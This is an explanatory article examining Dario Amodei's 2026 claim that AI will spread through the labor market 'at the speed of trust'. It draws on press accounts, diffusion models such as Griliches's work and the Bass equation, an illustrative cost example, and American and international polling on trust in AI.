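# Dario Amodei's claim that AI will "diffuse at the speed of trust" in the labor market

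## What did Amodei say about trust and jobs, and what did he mean?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In April 2026 he told the Financial Times (FT) that AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust", and that trust is in short supply. Diffusion here has its usual economic meaning of a technology spreading through an economy over time, as more people and firms use it and use it for more tasks. He made the remark in a conversation about jobs. Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within a few years. If AI reaches workplaces only as fast as people come to trust it, its effects on employment should arrive at that pace too.

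Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start Anthropic (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its revenue went from about $100 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times podcast episode *AI Labs* (May 2026). Amodei therefore has a commercial interest in the public's trust in AI, which affects demand for his company's product.

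### The lunch and the reported wording

John Thornhill, the Financial Times's innovation editor, interviewed Amodei in San Francisco for the paper's "Lunch with the FT" series. The interview appeared in mid-April; Zazoom's *Dario Amodei Anthropic* (2026), an item on an Italian news aggregator, summarized it on April 18. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The company was also preparing for a stock-market listing.

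The quotations below come from other outlets' accounts of the interview, which quote Amodei in fragments, and not from the FT's own text. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, a short item on a technology news site, opens with Amodei's confidence that ever larger models will keep improving. It then turns to jobs, gives the line about the speed of trust and adds that trust is scarce. Amodei then voices two questions from a doubtful public: "Is that just propaganda? Is that just vaporware that's not going to happen?" (Vaporware is a product that a company announces but never ships.) He answers, "We actually have to make it happen." The item then covers the industry's undelivered promises and Amodei's view that companies cannot risk playing down the disruption.

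The fullest account in English is Wombatech's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has a warning for AI companies*, a copy of a Times of India article. It quotes Amodei as saying, "We should not deny that the disruption is going to happen." He added that the gains must be great enough to give the industry "a tool to address the disruption."

The word "only" matters to the meaning of Amodei's famous line, but he may not have said it. The Decoder and Wombatech both leave it outside the quotation marks. Lapshin and Kotova, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, put it inside, quoting him as saying that AI can "only spread at the speed of trust". But their article is machine-translated, so the quotation has been translated out of English and back. In the same article, Amodei's "big blob of compute", a nickname for his theory that more computing power keeps producing better models, appears as the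 "Big Computing Coma", so the exact wording is unreliable. Still, all three accounts include "only", which suggests that the FT printed it, either inside or outside the quotation marks.

With the word "only", the claim means that AI cannot spread faster than trust permits, although cost, bad software or slow management might hold it back further. Without "only", the claim is looser, something like a rule of thumb that trust and the spread of AI tend to move together. Most readers saw the stronger version, which is also the more interesting one to test.

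In these accounts, Amodei doesn't specify whose trust he meant, or trust in what. An accountant who doubts a model's figures distrusts the tool. A hospital that suspects its vendor of mishandling patient records distrusts the supplier, but may think the tool works well. A voter who believes that AI companies will enrich themselves at everyone else's expense distrusts the industry, but may still use a chatbot every day. Amodei seems to have had the voter in mind, because "propaganda" is a charge against an industry. Yet the people who decide whether AI enters a workplace are mostly managers. Within weeks of Amodei's saying that trust was short, Thornhill remarked on the Financial Times podcast that about a thousand customers were each paying Anthropic a million dollars a year. Both can be true, but the reported remarks contain no argument that public suspicion slows diffusion.

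### What "that" refers to

It is unclear what "that" refers to in Amodei's two questions about propaganda and vaporware. It could mean the promised benefits of AI or the warnings, including the warning about jobs. He had written at length about both benefits and dangers. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what AI could do for medicine, economic development and peace, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) described the dangers.

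A reader who knew how Amodei's earlier warnings had been received could easily hear the questions at the lunch as a complaint that people think the talk of disruption is hype. Critics had accused him of using alarm as a sales technique since at least May 2025, when he first gave his forecast of job losses to the news site Axios. CNN (2025) judged that forecast "calibrated to sound just outrageous enough to draw attention" to Anthropic's work, days after the company had released a major update to Claude. Thornhill raised a similar complaint at the lunch, telling Amodei that many people took the alarm over Mythos for marketing. By Thornhill's account on the podcast, Amodei laughed. Amodei had also said of the job losses, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), "It sounds crazy, and people just don't believe it."

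Some short summaries of the interview encourage the reading that the industry loses trust by hiding job losses. Inshorts' *AI job disruption is real*, from a news-digest app, has Amodei warning that ignoring the disruption risks eroding public trust, and it omits the undelivered promises. Wombatech opens the same way and mentions the promises only further down. The view is sensible, and Amodei probably holds it, since he said that companies should not deny the disruption, but it is different from his point about vaporware.

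The main reason to think Amodei meant the benefits is his next sentence, "We actually have to make it happen." That sentence answers the question just asked, and "it" refers to the same thing as the earlier "that". Amodei has spent a year calling mass job loss a danger, so he would hardly tell his industry to bring it about. The word "vaporware" also suggests he meant the benefits, because it describes something customers were looking forward to, which a wave of unemployment is not.

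The surrounding text supports this reading. The Decoder explains after the quotation that the industry has not yet delivered on its upbeat promises. Wombatech gives the same explanation just before the quotation and attributes to Amodei, without quoting him, the view that skepticism is rational until ordinary people can feel the benefits. Eighteen months before the lunch, he worried in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies that talk about the technology's amazing benefits "can come off like propagandists". He returned to the subject in an August 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), writing that most people find the promise of an AI cure for cancer "deceptive". The criticism he found most accurate, as Fortune (2026) quoted the post, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

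The benefits reading is therefore much better supported. The sentence Amodei spoke just before "Is that just propaganda?" would settle the question, but none of these accounts includes it.

In The Decoder's paraphrase, part of the problem is that warnings are already piling up but the benefits have not come, so the public hears a lot about losses and has little to set against them. Lapshin and Kotova report something slightly different: people will question AI until its positive effects are strong enough to override the economic shocks. If the industry lost trust by breaking promises, keeping a few large ones should help, and a cure for a cancer would count for a lot. But if people are weighing gains against losses, the same cure might do little for the trust of someone whose profession has stopped recruiting.

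### The prediction about entry-level jobs

Nearly every account of the lunch repeats the 50 percent figure, and several present it as news, though it was eleven months old. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, as Fortune (2026) recounted in July. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the job figure in January 2026, with a five-year horizon, according to Lapshin and Kotova's summary.

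Accounts disagree on whether he repeated the 50 percent prediction to Thornhill. Wombatech says he made it while speaking to the FT. Zazoom also presents it as part of the interview, with the softer wording of "up to" 50 percent in the coming years. Neither quotes him saying it, though Wombatech quotes him freely on other matters. The Decoder calls it "his own prediction" and lists it among warnings already in circulation, which suggests he made it earlier. Lapshin and Kotova attribute it to the January essay rather than the interview. Most likely, the FT supplied the number as background or Amodei alluded to it in passing, and other outlets then reported it as a new forecast.

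This affects the forecast's deadline. One to five years from May 2025 runs to May 2030 at the latest. Five years from the January essay ends in January 2031, and treating the lunch as a new prediction moves the deadline to April 2031. These accounts of the lunch also omit the unemployment figure, which was the more alarming half of the original forecast and much the easier half to check against official statistics. The remaining claim is only that half of entry-level office work "could" go.

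Amodei's tone on jobs was also changing at the time. Within three weeks of the interview he was discussing the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total demand rises. By this logic, cheaper legal work would attract more clients and lead to more lawyers being employed. Fortune (2026), which reported this in May, pointed out that Amodei weakened the argument almost immediately by saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. Both that caveat and the remark about trust concern speed. New demand and new occupations take time to appear, so the pace of diffusion could determine whether displaced workers can find other work.

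At the lunch, Amodei described scarce trust as a problem for the industry to solve. If the industry solves it, then by his premise AI will spread faster, and presumably so will the disruption he says nobody should deny. In the accounts quoted here, he did not say that distrust protects workers or that slow diffusion would be good.

### An older phrase

"The speed of trust" was a management slogan long before Amodei applied it to AI. Stephen M. R. Covey, an American business consultant, made it the title of a 2006 book. He argued that when people who work together trust each other less, they check up on one another, so everything takes longer and costs more. He called this loss a tax, and called the gains in speed and cost from higher trust a dividend. In *Emergent Strategy* (2017), a book for community organizers, adrienne maree brown lists "move at the speed of trust" as a principle, meaning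 that a group should go no faster than its relationships can bear.

By 2026 the phrase was in common use, and there is no sign that Amodei was thinking of either Covey or brown. Like brown, who wrote about organizers, he treats trust as a limit on pace, and like Covey, he wants more of it so that things can move. But Covey and brown were writing about people who deal with each other repeatedly and can learn from experience who is reliable. Amodei applied the phrase to an entire economy, where most people have never met anyone from an AI company and have to judge the industry from a distance.

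### Four claims in one

Amodei's remark runs together several propositions that could be true or false separately. Trust might be scarce, for instance, and have almost no effect on how quickly firms install AI. Taken apart, the claim comes to this:

1. **Trust limits how fast AI spreads.** This would be wrong if firms took up AI at much the same rate whether or not people trusted it, or if other obstacles explained the delays. Amodei has himself described one such obstacle. In another interview he said that job disruption lags behind what the technology can do because someone has to carry out the messy business of applying it inside a large bank or company. That is friction, and it would exist even if everyone involved trusted AI completely.

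2. **Trust is scarce.** Surveys can speak to this directly, provided that they separate trust in the tool from trust in the supplier and the industry. A single question about whether people "trust AI" could produce almost any answer.

3. **Trust is scarce because the benefits have not arrived.** This is a claim about causes, and it has rivals: fear for one's job, experience of the tools' mistakes, or a resentment of technology companies that is older than AI. If Amodei is right, people who have clearly gained from AI should trust the industry more than similar people who have not, and trust should rise as the gains spread.

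4. **Large enough benefits can pay for the disruption.** The reported remarks leave the word "tool" unexplained. The natural interpretation is money: an economy that AI has made much richer could afford to support the people AI has put out of work. That is plausible as arithmetic, but the size of a gain does not determine who receives it. A graduate whom no firm will hire gets nothing from a larger national income unless a government, or somebody else, moves part of it in that direction.

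## How does a new technology spread, and where does trust come in?

Most successful technologies spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain, so a graph of users over time looks like a stretched S. Amodei's remark is about how steep that curve will be for AI. For decades before AI came along, researchers had argued about what makes the curve steep, with economists tending to credit profit and sociologists giving more weight to what people hear from each other.

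### Hybrid corn

The standard economic account comes from American farming. Seed companies began selling hybrid corn on a large scale in the early 1930s, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than the corn farmers had been growing. Even so, Iowa farmers started using it years before Alabama farmers and converted their fields much faster. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted an S-curve to the records of each state and farming district and described each place with three numbers: when adoption got going (the origin), how fast it rose (the slope), and where it leveled off (the ceiling).

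Profit largely explained all three, as Griliches showed in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960). Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the places with the biggest markets. Parts of Iowa had 10 percent of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936. Parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948, but good hybrids for the South had begun to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the delay was not simply due to stubborn farmers.

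Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. A 20 percent improvement is worth ten extra bushels on an acre that yields fifty, but only four on an acre that yields twenty. Hybrid seed also ended up more widely used where the gain was larger. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share had leveled off at 30 to 60 percent because the seed often wasn't profitable on their poorer land.

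Griliches wrote that farmers doubted the new corn was any good, and that almost none of them planted their whole acreage with it on the first try. But he tied this doubt to profit rather than treating it as a separate cause of delay. A big difference in yield shows up after fewer harvests than a small one, so farmers who stood to profit more from switching were also convinced sooner. On this view, Amodei has the order wrong, or at least incomplete, because how fast trust grows depends on profit.

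Griliches's findings may not carry over to AI. He compared regions, so he could only explain what differed between them. If farmers everywhere had been equally wary, their wariness would have delayed adoption everywhere without showing up in the comparison. He accepted that personality and education might determine which individual farmers adopted first, but thought these differences mostly canceled out across whole regions.

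Corn is also unusually easy to judge. A farmer can plant two varieties side by side and weigh each harvest. A firm that uses AI to draft contracts may not learn for years which ones contain mistakes, and by then it may be using a different model.

### What people hear from each other

The sociologist Everett Rogers cared more about how an innovation looks to the people who might use it. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, lists five characteristics that speed adoption up or slow it down:

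- **Relative advantage:** how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. The perceived advantage matters more than the objective one.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs.
- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use. A health worker in the Peruvian village of Los Molinos tried to explain germs to villagers as a reason for boiling their drinking water. They didn't follow the theory, and the campaign failed.
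- **Trialability:** whether people can test it on a small scale first, as the corn farmers did.
- **Observability:** whether other people can see the results.

*Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing*, which applies the theory to cancer screening, reports that these characteristics explain between 49 and 87 percent of the variation in adoption rates. That is a large share, but the range is wide and doesn't show how much each characteristic contributes.

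AI chatbots do very well on trialability, since anyone can try one in a minute at little or no cost. They do worse on observability, because nobody can see how much of a colleague's report came from an AI, or how many mistakes the colleague had to fix before sending it. Neighbors can see solar panels on a roof, by contrast, and in a California survey that Rogers cites, the typical owner had shown the equipment to about six people.

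Much of Rogers's theory depends on trust, though it isn't on his list. People can seldom be sure that a new thing is better than the old one, and he found that most of them ask people like themselves who have already tried it rather than consult scientific studies. He estimated that adoption takes off when about 10 to 25 percent of potential users have adopted, because these conversations then start to multiply. If he was right, an accountant telling another accountant that a model saved her a weekend of work does more to spread AI than an essay by the head of an AI company.

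That kind of advice may be less useful for AI than it was for corn. Rogers noted that users often change an innovation as they adopt it, which he called re-invention, and *A diffusion of innovations measurement scale* treats this as a sixth characteristic. Farmers could change little about hybrid seed, so one farmer's harvest was a good guide to what a neighbor could expect. But one firm might use a language model to draft contracts and another to answer complaints, and success with contracts is only weak evidence that the model will handle complaints well.

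### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, put the influence of earlier buyers into an equation. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) (the journal printed "for" and "Model" in the wrong order) tested it on sales of eleven consumer products. Its basic assumption is that the time at which people first buy something depends on how many others have already bought it. In its usual form the model is:

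dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The symbols mean the following:

- **t** is time since launch, here in years.
- **F** is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **dF/dt** is the rate at which that share is growing.
- **1 − F** is the share of eventual adopters who have not adopted yet.
- **p** is the coefficient of innovation, the part of the adoption rate that doesn't depend on other users. Advertising works through p.
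- **q** is the coefficient of imitation, the part that grows as more people adopt. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, interpret it as favorable word of mouth.

The term p + qF is therefore the yearly rate at which holdouts adopt. For past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38. With these values, holdouts adopt at 3 percent a year at launch, when F is zero, and at 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22 percent a year, when half of the eventual adopters have joined. Growth slows after that because fewer holdouts remain, which gives the curve its S shape.

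Solving the equation from F = 0 gives the time until half of the eventual adopters have joined, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With the average values this comes to about 6.6 years, but the values vary. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models and related the parameters to the type of innovation and the country, among other things. The following example uses round numbers to illustrate how the model behaves and is not a forecast for AI.

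Distrust could lower q, because wary people need to hear more good reports before they act. Halving q alone delays the halfway point from 6.6 years to about 9.6. Distrust could also lower p, if buyers stop believing what vendors tell them. Halving both p and q doubles every waiting time in the model, which delays the halfway point to about 13.1 years.

Distrust could instead reduce the number of firms that ever adopt AI without slowing adoption among the rest. Suppose only 60 percent of firms are willing to use AI. Half of those firms still adopt within 6.6 years, but they make up only 30 percent of all firms. Adoption reaches half of all firms only when five-sixths of the willing ones have adopted, which takes about 10.3 years. If fewer than half of firms are willing, adoption never reaches that level.

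Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that the equation assumes people begin influencing each other immediately, whereas many products go through a long quiet period before they take off. Two products with very different quiet periods can have similar values of p and q. If distrust makes everyone hesitate for two years and then has no further effect, adoption follows the same curve two years later.

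| What distrust does | Years until half of eventual adopters have joined | Years until half of all firms have joined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Delays the start by two years | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Halves q | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Halves p and q | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Cuts the ceiling to 60% of firms | 6.6 | 10.3 |

Distrust could delay the start of AI adoption (the origin), slow its spread (the slope) or limit how many firms ever adopt it (the ceiling). The difference matters for workers because a later start or slower spread postpones AI's arrival in an office, while a lower ceiling keeps it out of some offices permanently. Amodei's word "speed" fits the slope best. If distrust mainly lowers the ceiling, AI could spread quickly among the firms that want it and then stop.

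A slower spread and a lower ceiling can look alike for years. In this example, five years after launch, 21 percent of all firms use the technology if q is halved, and 20 percent use it under the 60 percent ceiling. After eight years the figures are 40 and 39 percent. The paths separate later, reaching 92 and 60 percent after twenty years. Only the first several years of data on AI adoption exist so far, so anyone using them should be careful about saying whether resistance is slowing adoption or capping it.

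Lilien and colleagues note that researchers have mostly fitted the model to innovations that succeeded, and that in its basic form word of mouth is always favorable. Even a customer who has had a terrible experience counts as an adopter and helps to recruit the next one. They give the film *Waterworld* as an example of bad word of mouth, which called for heavy advertising at the start, before the news got around. Leaving out bad word of mouth is a serious omission for a technology that people distrust, and lowering q only partly makes up for it.

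Trust can also spread between people who never meet. Muller and Peres describe how a product's wide acceptance in one country can make it seem less risky and more legitimate to buyers in another. The same might happen between industries, for example if hospitals were somewhat reassured by seeing banks use AI.

Bass's equation counts only first purchases. A law firm that buys one chatbot subscription and one that hands over all its drafting are both adopters, although only the second has changed how many people it needs. Trust affects how deeply a firm uses the technology.

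### One firm's decision

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the decision works. A firm needs a routine document. An employee, assumed to make no mistakes, can draft it for $40. AI can draft it for $1, but some AI drafts contain a serious error, which costs the firm $500 if nobody notices it. A checker who catches every error costs $25 per document, and each bad draft the checker finds costs another $40 for an employee to redo.

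Let e be the share of AI drafts that contain an error. The firm's average cost per document is then:

- **Employee drafts it:** $40
- **AI drafts it, with checking:** $1 + $25 + $40e
- **AI drafts it, without checking:** $1 + $500e

If e is the AI's error rate, AI with a checker costs less than the employee when 26 + 40e is less than 40, so when e is below 35 percent. Dropping the checker saves money when 1 + 500e is less than 26 + 40e, so when e is below about 5.4 percent. A firm will avoid AI if it believes the error rate is above 35 percent, use AI with a checker if it believes the rate is between 5.4 and 35 percent, and use AI without a checker if it believes the rate is below 5.4 percent.

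The firm chooses according to the error rate it believes in, but it pays according to the real one:

| Real error rate | Employee | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 | $26.80 | $11 |
| 10% | $40 | $30 | $51 |
| 20% | $40 | $34 | $101 |
| 40% | $40 | $42 | $201 |

Suppose the real error rate is 10 percent, so the best choice is AI with checking, at $30 a document. A firm that thinks the rate is 40 percent trusts AI too little. It keeps its employee and pays $40, or $10 more than necessary. A firm that thinks the rate is 2 percent drops the checker and pays $51, so its excess trust costs it $21 a document and leaves it worse off than if it had kept the employee. Excessive caution can be expensive too. If the real error rate is 2 percent, a firm that avoids AI wastes $29 on every document.

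The two thresholds have very different effects on employment. When the firm goes from no AI to checked AI at a 10 percent error rate, its spending on human work falls from $40 to $29 per document, because people still check the drafts and fix the bad ones. When the firm stops checking drafts, that spending falls to zero. In this example, most of the job loss comes when a firm that already uses AI trusts it enough to stop checking. A survey that recorded only whether the firm used AI would not detect this change.

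If the checker cost $10 instead of $25, the firm would use AI at any believed error rate up to 72.5 percent and keep the checker until that rate fell below about 2.2 percent. AI could therefore spread to firms that thought it was wrong more often than right, if checking were cheap enough. With a $25 checker and a cost of $5,000 for each unnoticed error, the firm would still start using AI at 35 percent, because the checker catches every error, but it would keep checking until the rate fell to about half a percent.

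### Trust in what?

The most widely used definition of trust in management research comes from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They named three grounds for trust. Ability is competence at the task. Benevolence is wishing the truster well, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable, which includes keeping promises.

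By this definition, the firm that checks every draft doesn't trust the AI very much, and checking means it doesn't need to. This is a problem for the strict version of Amodei's claim, in which AI can spread *only* as fast as people trust it, because in the example AI spreads to every firm that expects fewer than 35 errors in 100 drafts. Those firms need some confidence in the tool, but relying on it without checking requires much more and comes later. The claim is more plausible for how much users rely on AI than for how many users there are.

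In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers who study how people work with machines, argued that trust should match what the machine can actually do. People who trust a system beyond its abilities misuse it, and people who trust it too little leave a useful tool idle. The $21 loss is an example of too much trust, and the $10 loss is an example of too little. More trust is therefore not always better. If a vendor's advertising persuades the firm to drop its checker while the real error rate stays at 10 percent, trust and AI use both increase, but the firm is $21 worse off on every document. Experiments can test whether people actually match their reliance to a tool's accuracy.

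Trust in the tool, the supplier and the industry depends on these grounds to different degrees. Ability matters most for the tool. Lee and See adapted the other two grounds for machines, asking whether the way a system works suits the task and what its designers built it to do, but a firm with a pile of documents cares mainly about the error rate. Trust in the supplier requires all three, since even a competent vendor might triple its prices once the firm has let its drafting staff go. Doubts about the industry, and about the governments that oversee it, mostly concern benevolence and integrity.

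The FT remark was about the industry, and "propaganda" expresses doubt about its integrity. So does "vaporware", if the speaker suspects that the companies never meant to deliver. Amodei was more explicit in August 2026, when he described a public that suspects companies or governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", as Ma reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). Sizov's *Negative Reaction to AI Is "Fundamentally a Crisis of Trust"* (2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that he also named the technology industry. This suspicion is a doubt about benevolence. Someone who holds it may think the models work extremely well, and may be more worried because of that.

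A manager can share that low opinion of the industry and still pay $1 for a draft that would otherwise cost $40. Public suspicion slows the spread of AI only if it changes the manager's costs or takes the choice away. Clients might refuse to pay for AI-drafted work, or a legislature might require a person to review every document, which would keep the $25 checker employed however reliable the drafts became.

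## How scarce is trust in AI, and why?

Trust in AI is scarce in the United States and much of Europe, as Amodei said, but plentiful in China. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. How scarce trust looks depends partly on the wording of the question. In a Gallup survey of 3,270 adults in May 2026, 9 percent thought AI did more good than harm. Two months earlier, in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 34 percent expected more good than harm. Much of the gap probably comes from Gallup's middle option, equal amounts of good and harm, which 52 percent chose.

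The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026). The full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) give a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest survey, so the small changes since 2023 mean little.

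Concern is not the same as distrust, since people may worry about AI precisely because they think it works well.

### The tool, the companies and the government

Four 2026 surveys asked Americans directly about trust or confidence. In February, YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general. Quinnipiac's March poll asked how often people trust information that AI generates, and AI Directory (2026) published the breakdown. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses that use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, covers companies and the government.

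| Object of trust | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | YouGov | 35% trust it a fair amount or more; 58% not much or not at all |
| Information from AI | AI Directory, on Quinnipiac's poll | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time; 49% some of the time; 27% hardly ever |
| Businesses that use AI | Gallup | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly |
| U.S. companies that develop and use AI | Pew Research Center | 59% have little or no confidence that they will do so responsibly |
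| U.S. government as regulator | Pew Research Center | 67% have little or no confidence that it will regulate AI effectively |

More than three-quarters of Americans trust the information AI gives them only sometimes or rarely. Fortune (2026) cited this result as a sign of distrust, but trusting chatbots some of the time may be good judgment, since they are right about some things and wrong about others. Lee and See similarly argued that trust should match a machine's actual ability.

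Americans have also come to think slightly better of what AI can do. Between 2023 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that AI is worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. But their opinion of AI's effects has barely changed, with 39 percent now saying it does more harm than good, compared with 40 percent in 2023.

Few polls measure trust in a particular AI supplier, but surveys on both sides of the Atlantic show less trust in AI's makers as a group than in the technology itself, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests.

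### Countries and generations

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 39 percent in advanced economies and 57 percent in emerging ones.

The gaps between individual countries are wider. The public-relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. In its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87 percent of respondents in China trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in Britain and 32 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure calls for some caution because people may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust a technology their government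 promotes, and online polls in poorer countries tend to miss rural people.

Trust in government to regulate AI also varies by country. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to do this. In the median country 55 percent did, compared with 44 percent in the United States. Americans were also among the most worried about AI. Half were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

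The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a single year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

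Young adults are losing trust in AI fastest, even though they are among the people who know the tools best. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT.

### Baker's charge and Amodei's reply

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued on the podcast *All-In* that Amodei had helped create the public's hostility. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* identifies Baker as chief investment officer of Atreides Management. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI, co-hosts the podcast.

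The exchange began when Baker said that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim.

Baker's argument about public opinion didn't depend on the rumor. He said that Amodei's talk of danger had contributed to the public's negative view of AI, which was making business harder for AI companies and could make the United States lose its lead. The Rundown AI's *Dario Amodei logs on to answer the critics* reported that Baker also warned that this talk gave campaigns against data centers arguments to use. In a post on X, Baker wrote that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should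 be "a more positive advocate for his own industry" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*, 2026).

Amodei responded on X on August 15. He said that his messages had given about equal weight to risks and benefits, and complained that online clips made him sound gloomier than he was. He agreed that the public had a negative view of AI and called this a big problem, but denied that warnings were the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In the passage that Willison reproduced, he wrote that the causes of the public's suspicion went back decades and that AI was "just the latest iteration".

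Amodei said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win trust back, because the promise that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he said. He added that Anthropic was doing more in biology and medicine and had seen "early glimmers" of results. Until there were real achievements, he would avoid empty promises and talk honestly about risks. Ma quotes him as saying that, for public trust, honesty is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring the risks.

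Much of the post concerned regulation. Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either spread widely without rules or be left to a few companies under strict ones. He said that Anthropic's proposals put the burden on the largest developers and spared smaller ones. He also supported a body like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks replied that this would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses, and that models would wait in long queues for approval.

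Fortune later made a narrower version of Baker's criticism, arguing that by associating Anthropic so closely with safety, Amodei implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. He could imply this even if he spoke about AI's benefits as often as its risks.

Amodei's reply combines two explanations for distrust of AI companies, and they call for different remedies. If people distrust these companies because the benefits haven't arrived, delivering the benefits should help. But if people have distrusted companies in general for decades, they might welcome a cure for cancer and still expect the company that found it to overcharge them.

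### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

If Baker is right, hostility should rise after prominent warnings. The biggest jump in Pew's series, from 38 to 52 percent, came between 2022 and 2023, when several AI researchers and executives warned publicly that the technology could destroy humanity. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and many people were using or reading about such a tool for the first time, so the timing is consistent with nearly every other explanation as well as Baker's.

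Later warnings are a clearer test of whether such warnings raise public concern about AI. Amodei gave his forecast about entry-level jobs in late May 2025, and Pew began its next survey on June 9. Fifty percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 percent the previous August. After another year of warnings, the figure was 52 percent.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why the warning had spread so much further than earlier ones. Yet opinion seems to have changed little. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll by the Associated Press and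 the research organization NORC in which 64 percent said that it was developing too fast. The two pollsters asked different questions, so comparing their results could miss a small change, but probably not a large one.

Another poll, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), showed AI becoming more popular, with 46 percent viewing it favorably and 45 percent unfavorably in early October, against 42 and 51 percent a month before. This is weaker evidence against Baker than it appears. If the September interviews followed the first warnings, the warnings might have frightened people briefly, lowering AI's rating in September before it recovered in October. Republicans' net rating of AI fits that pattern, going from plus 17 in December 2025 to minus 1 in September and back to plus 15 in October. Trump had also held a summit with AI executives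 in the meantime, which may have reassured his supporters.

In the same poll, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei, 12 percent viewed him unfavorably and 6 percent favorably, which bears on his personal share of the blame. Still, people can hear a warning without knowing who gave it. When Quinnipiac asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent said very and 35 percent somewhat. AI leaders have probably contributed to that worry, although films were promoting it long before Anthropic existed.

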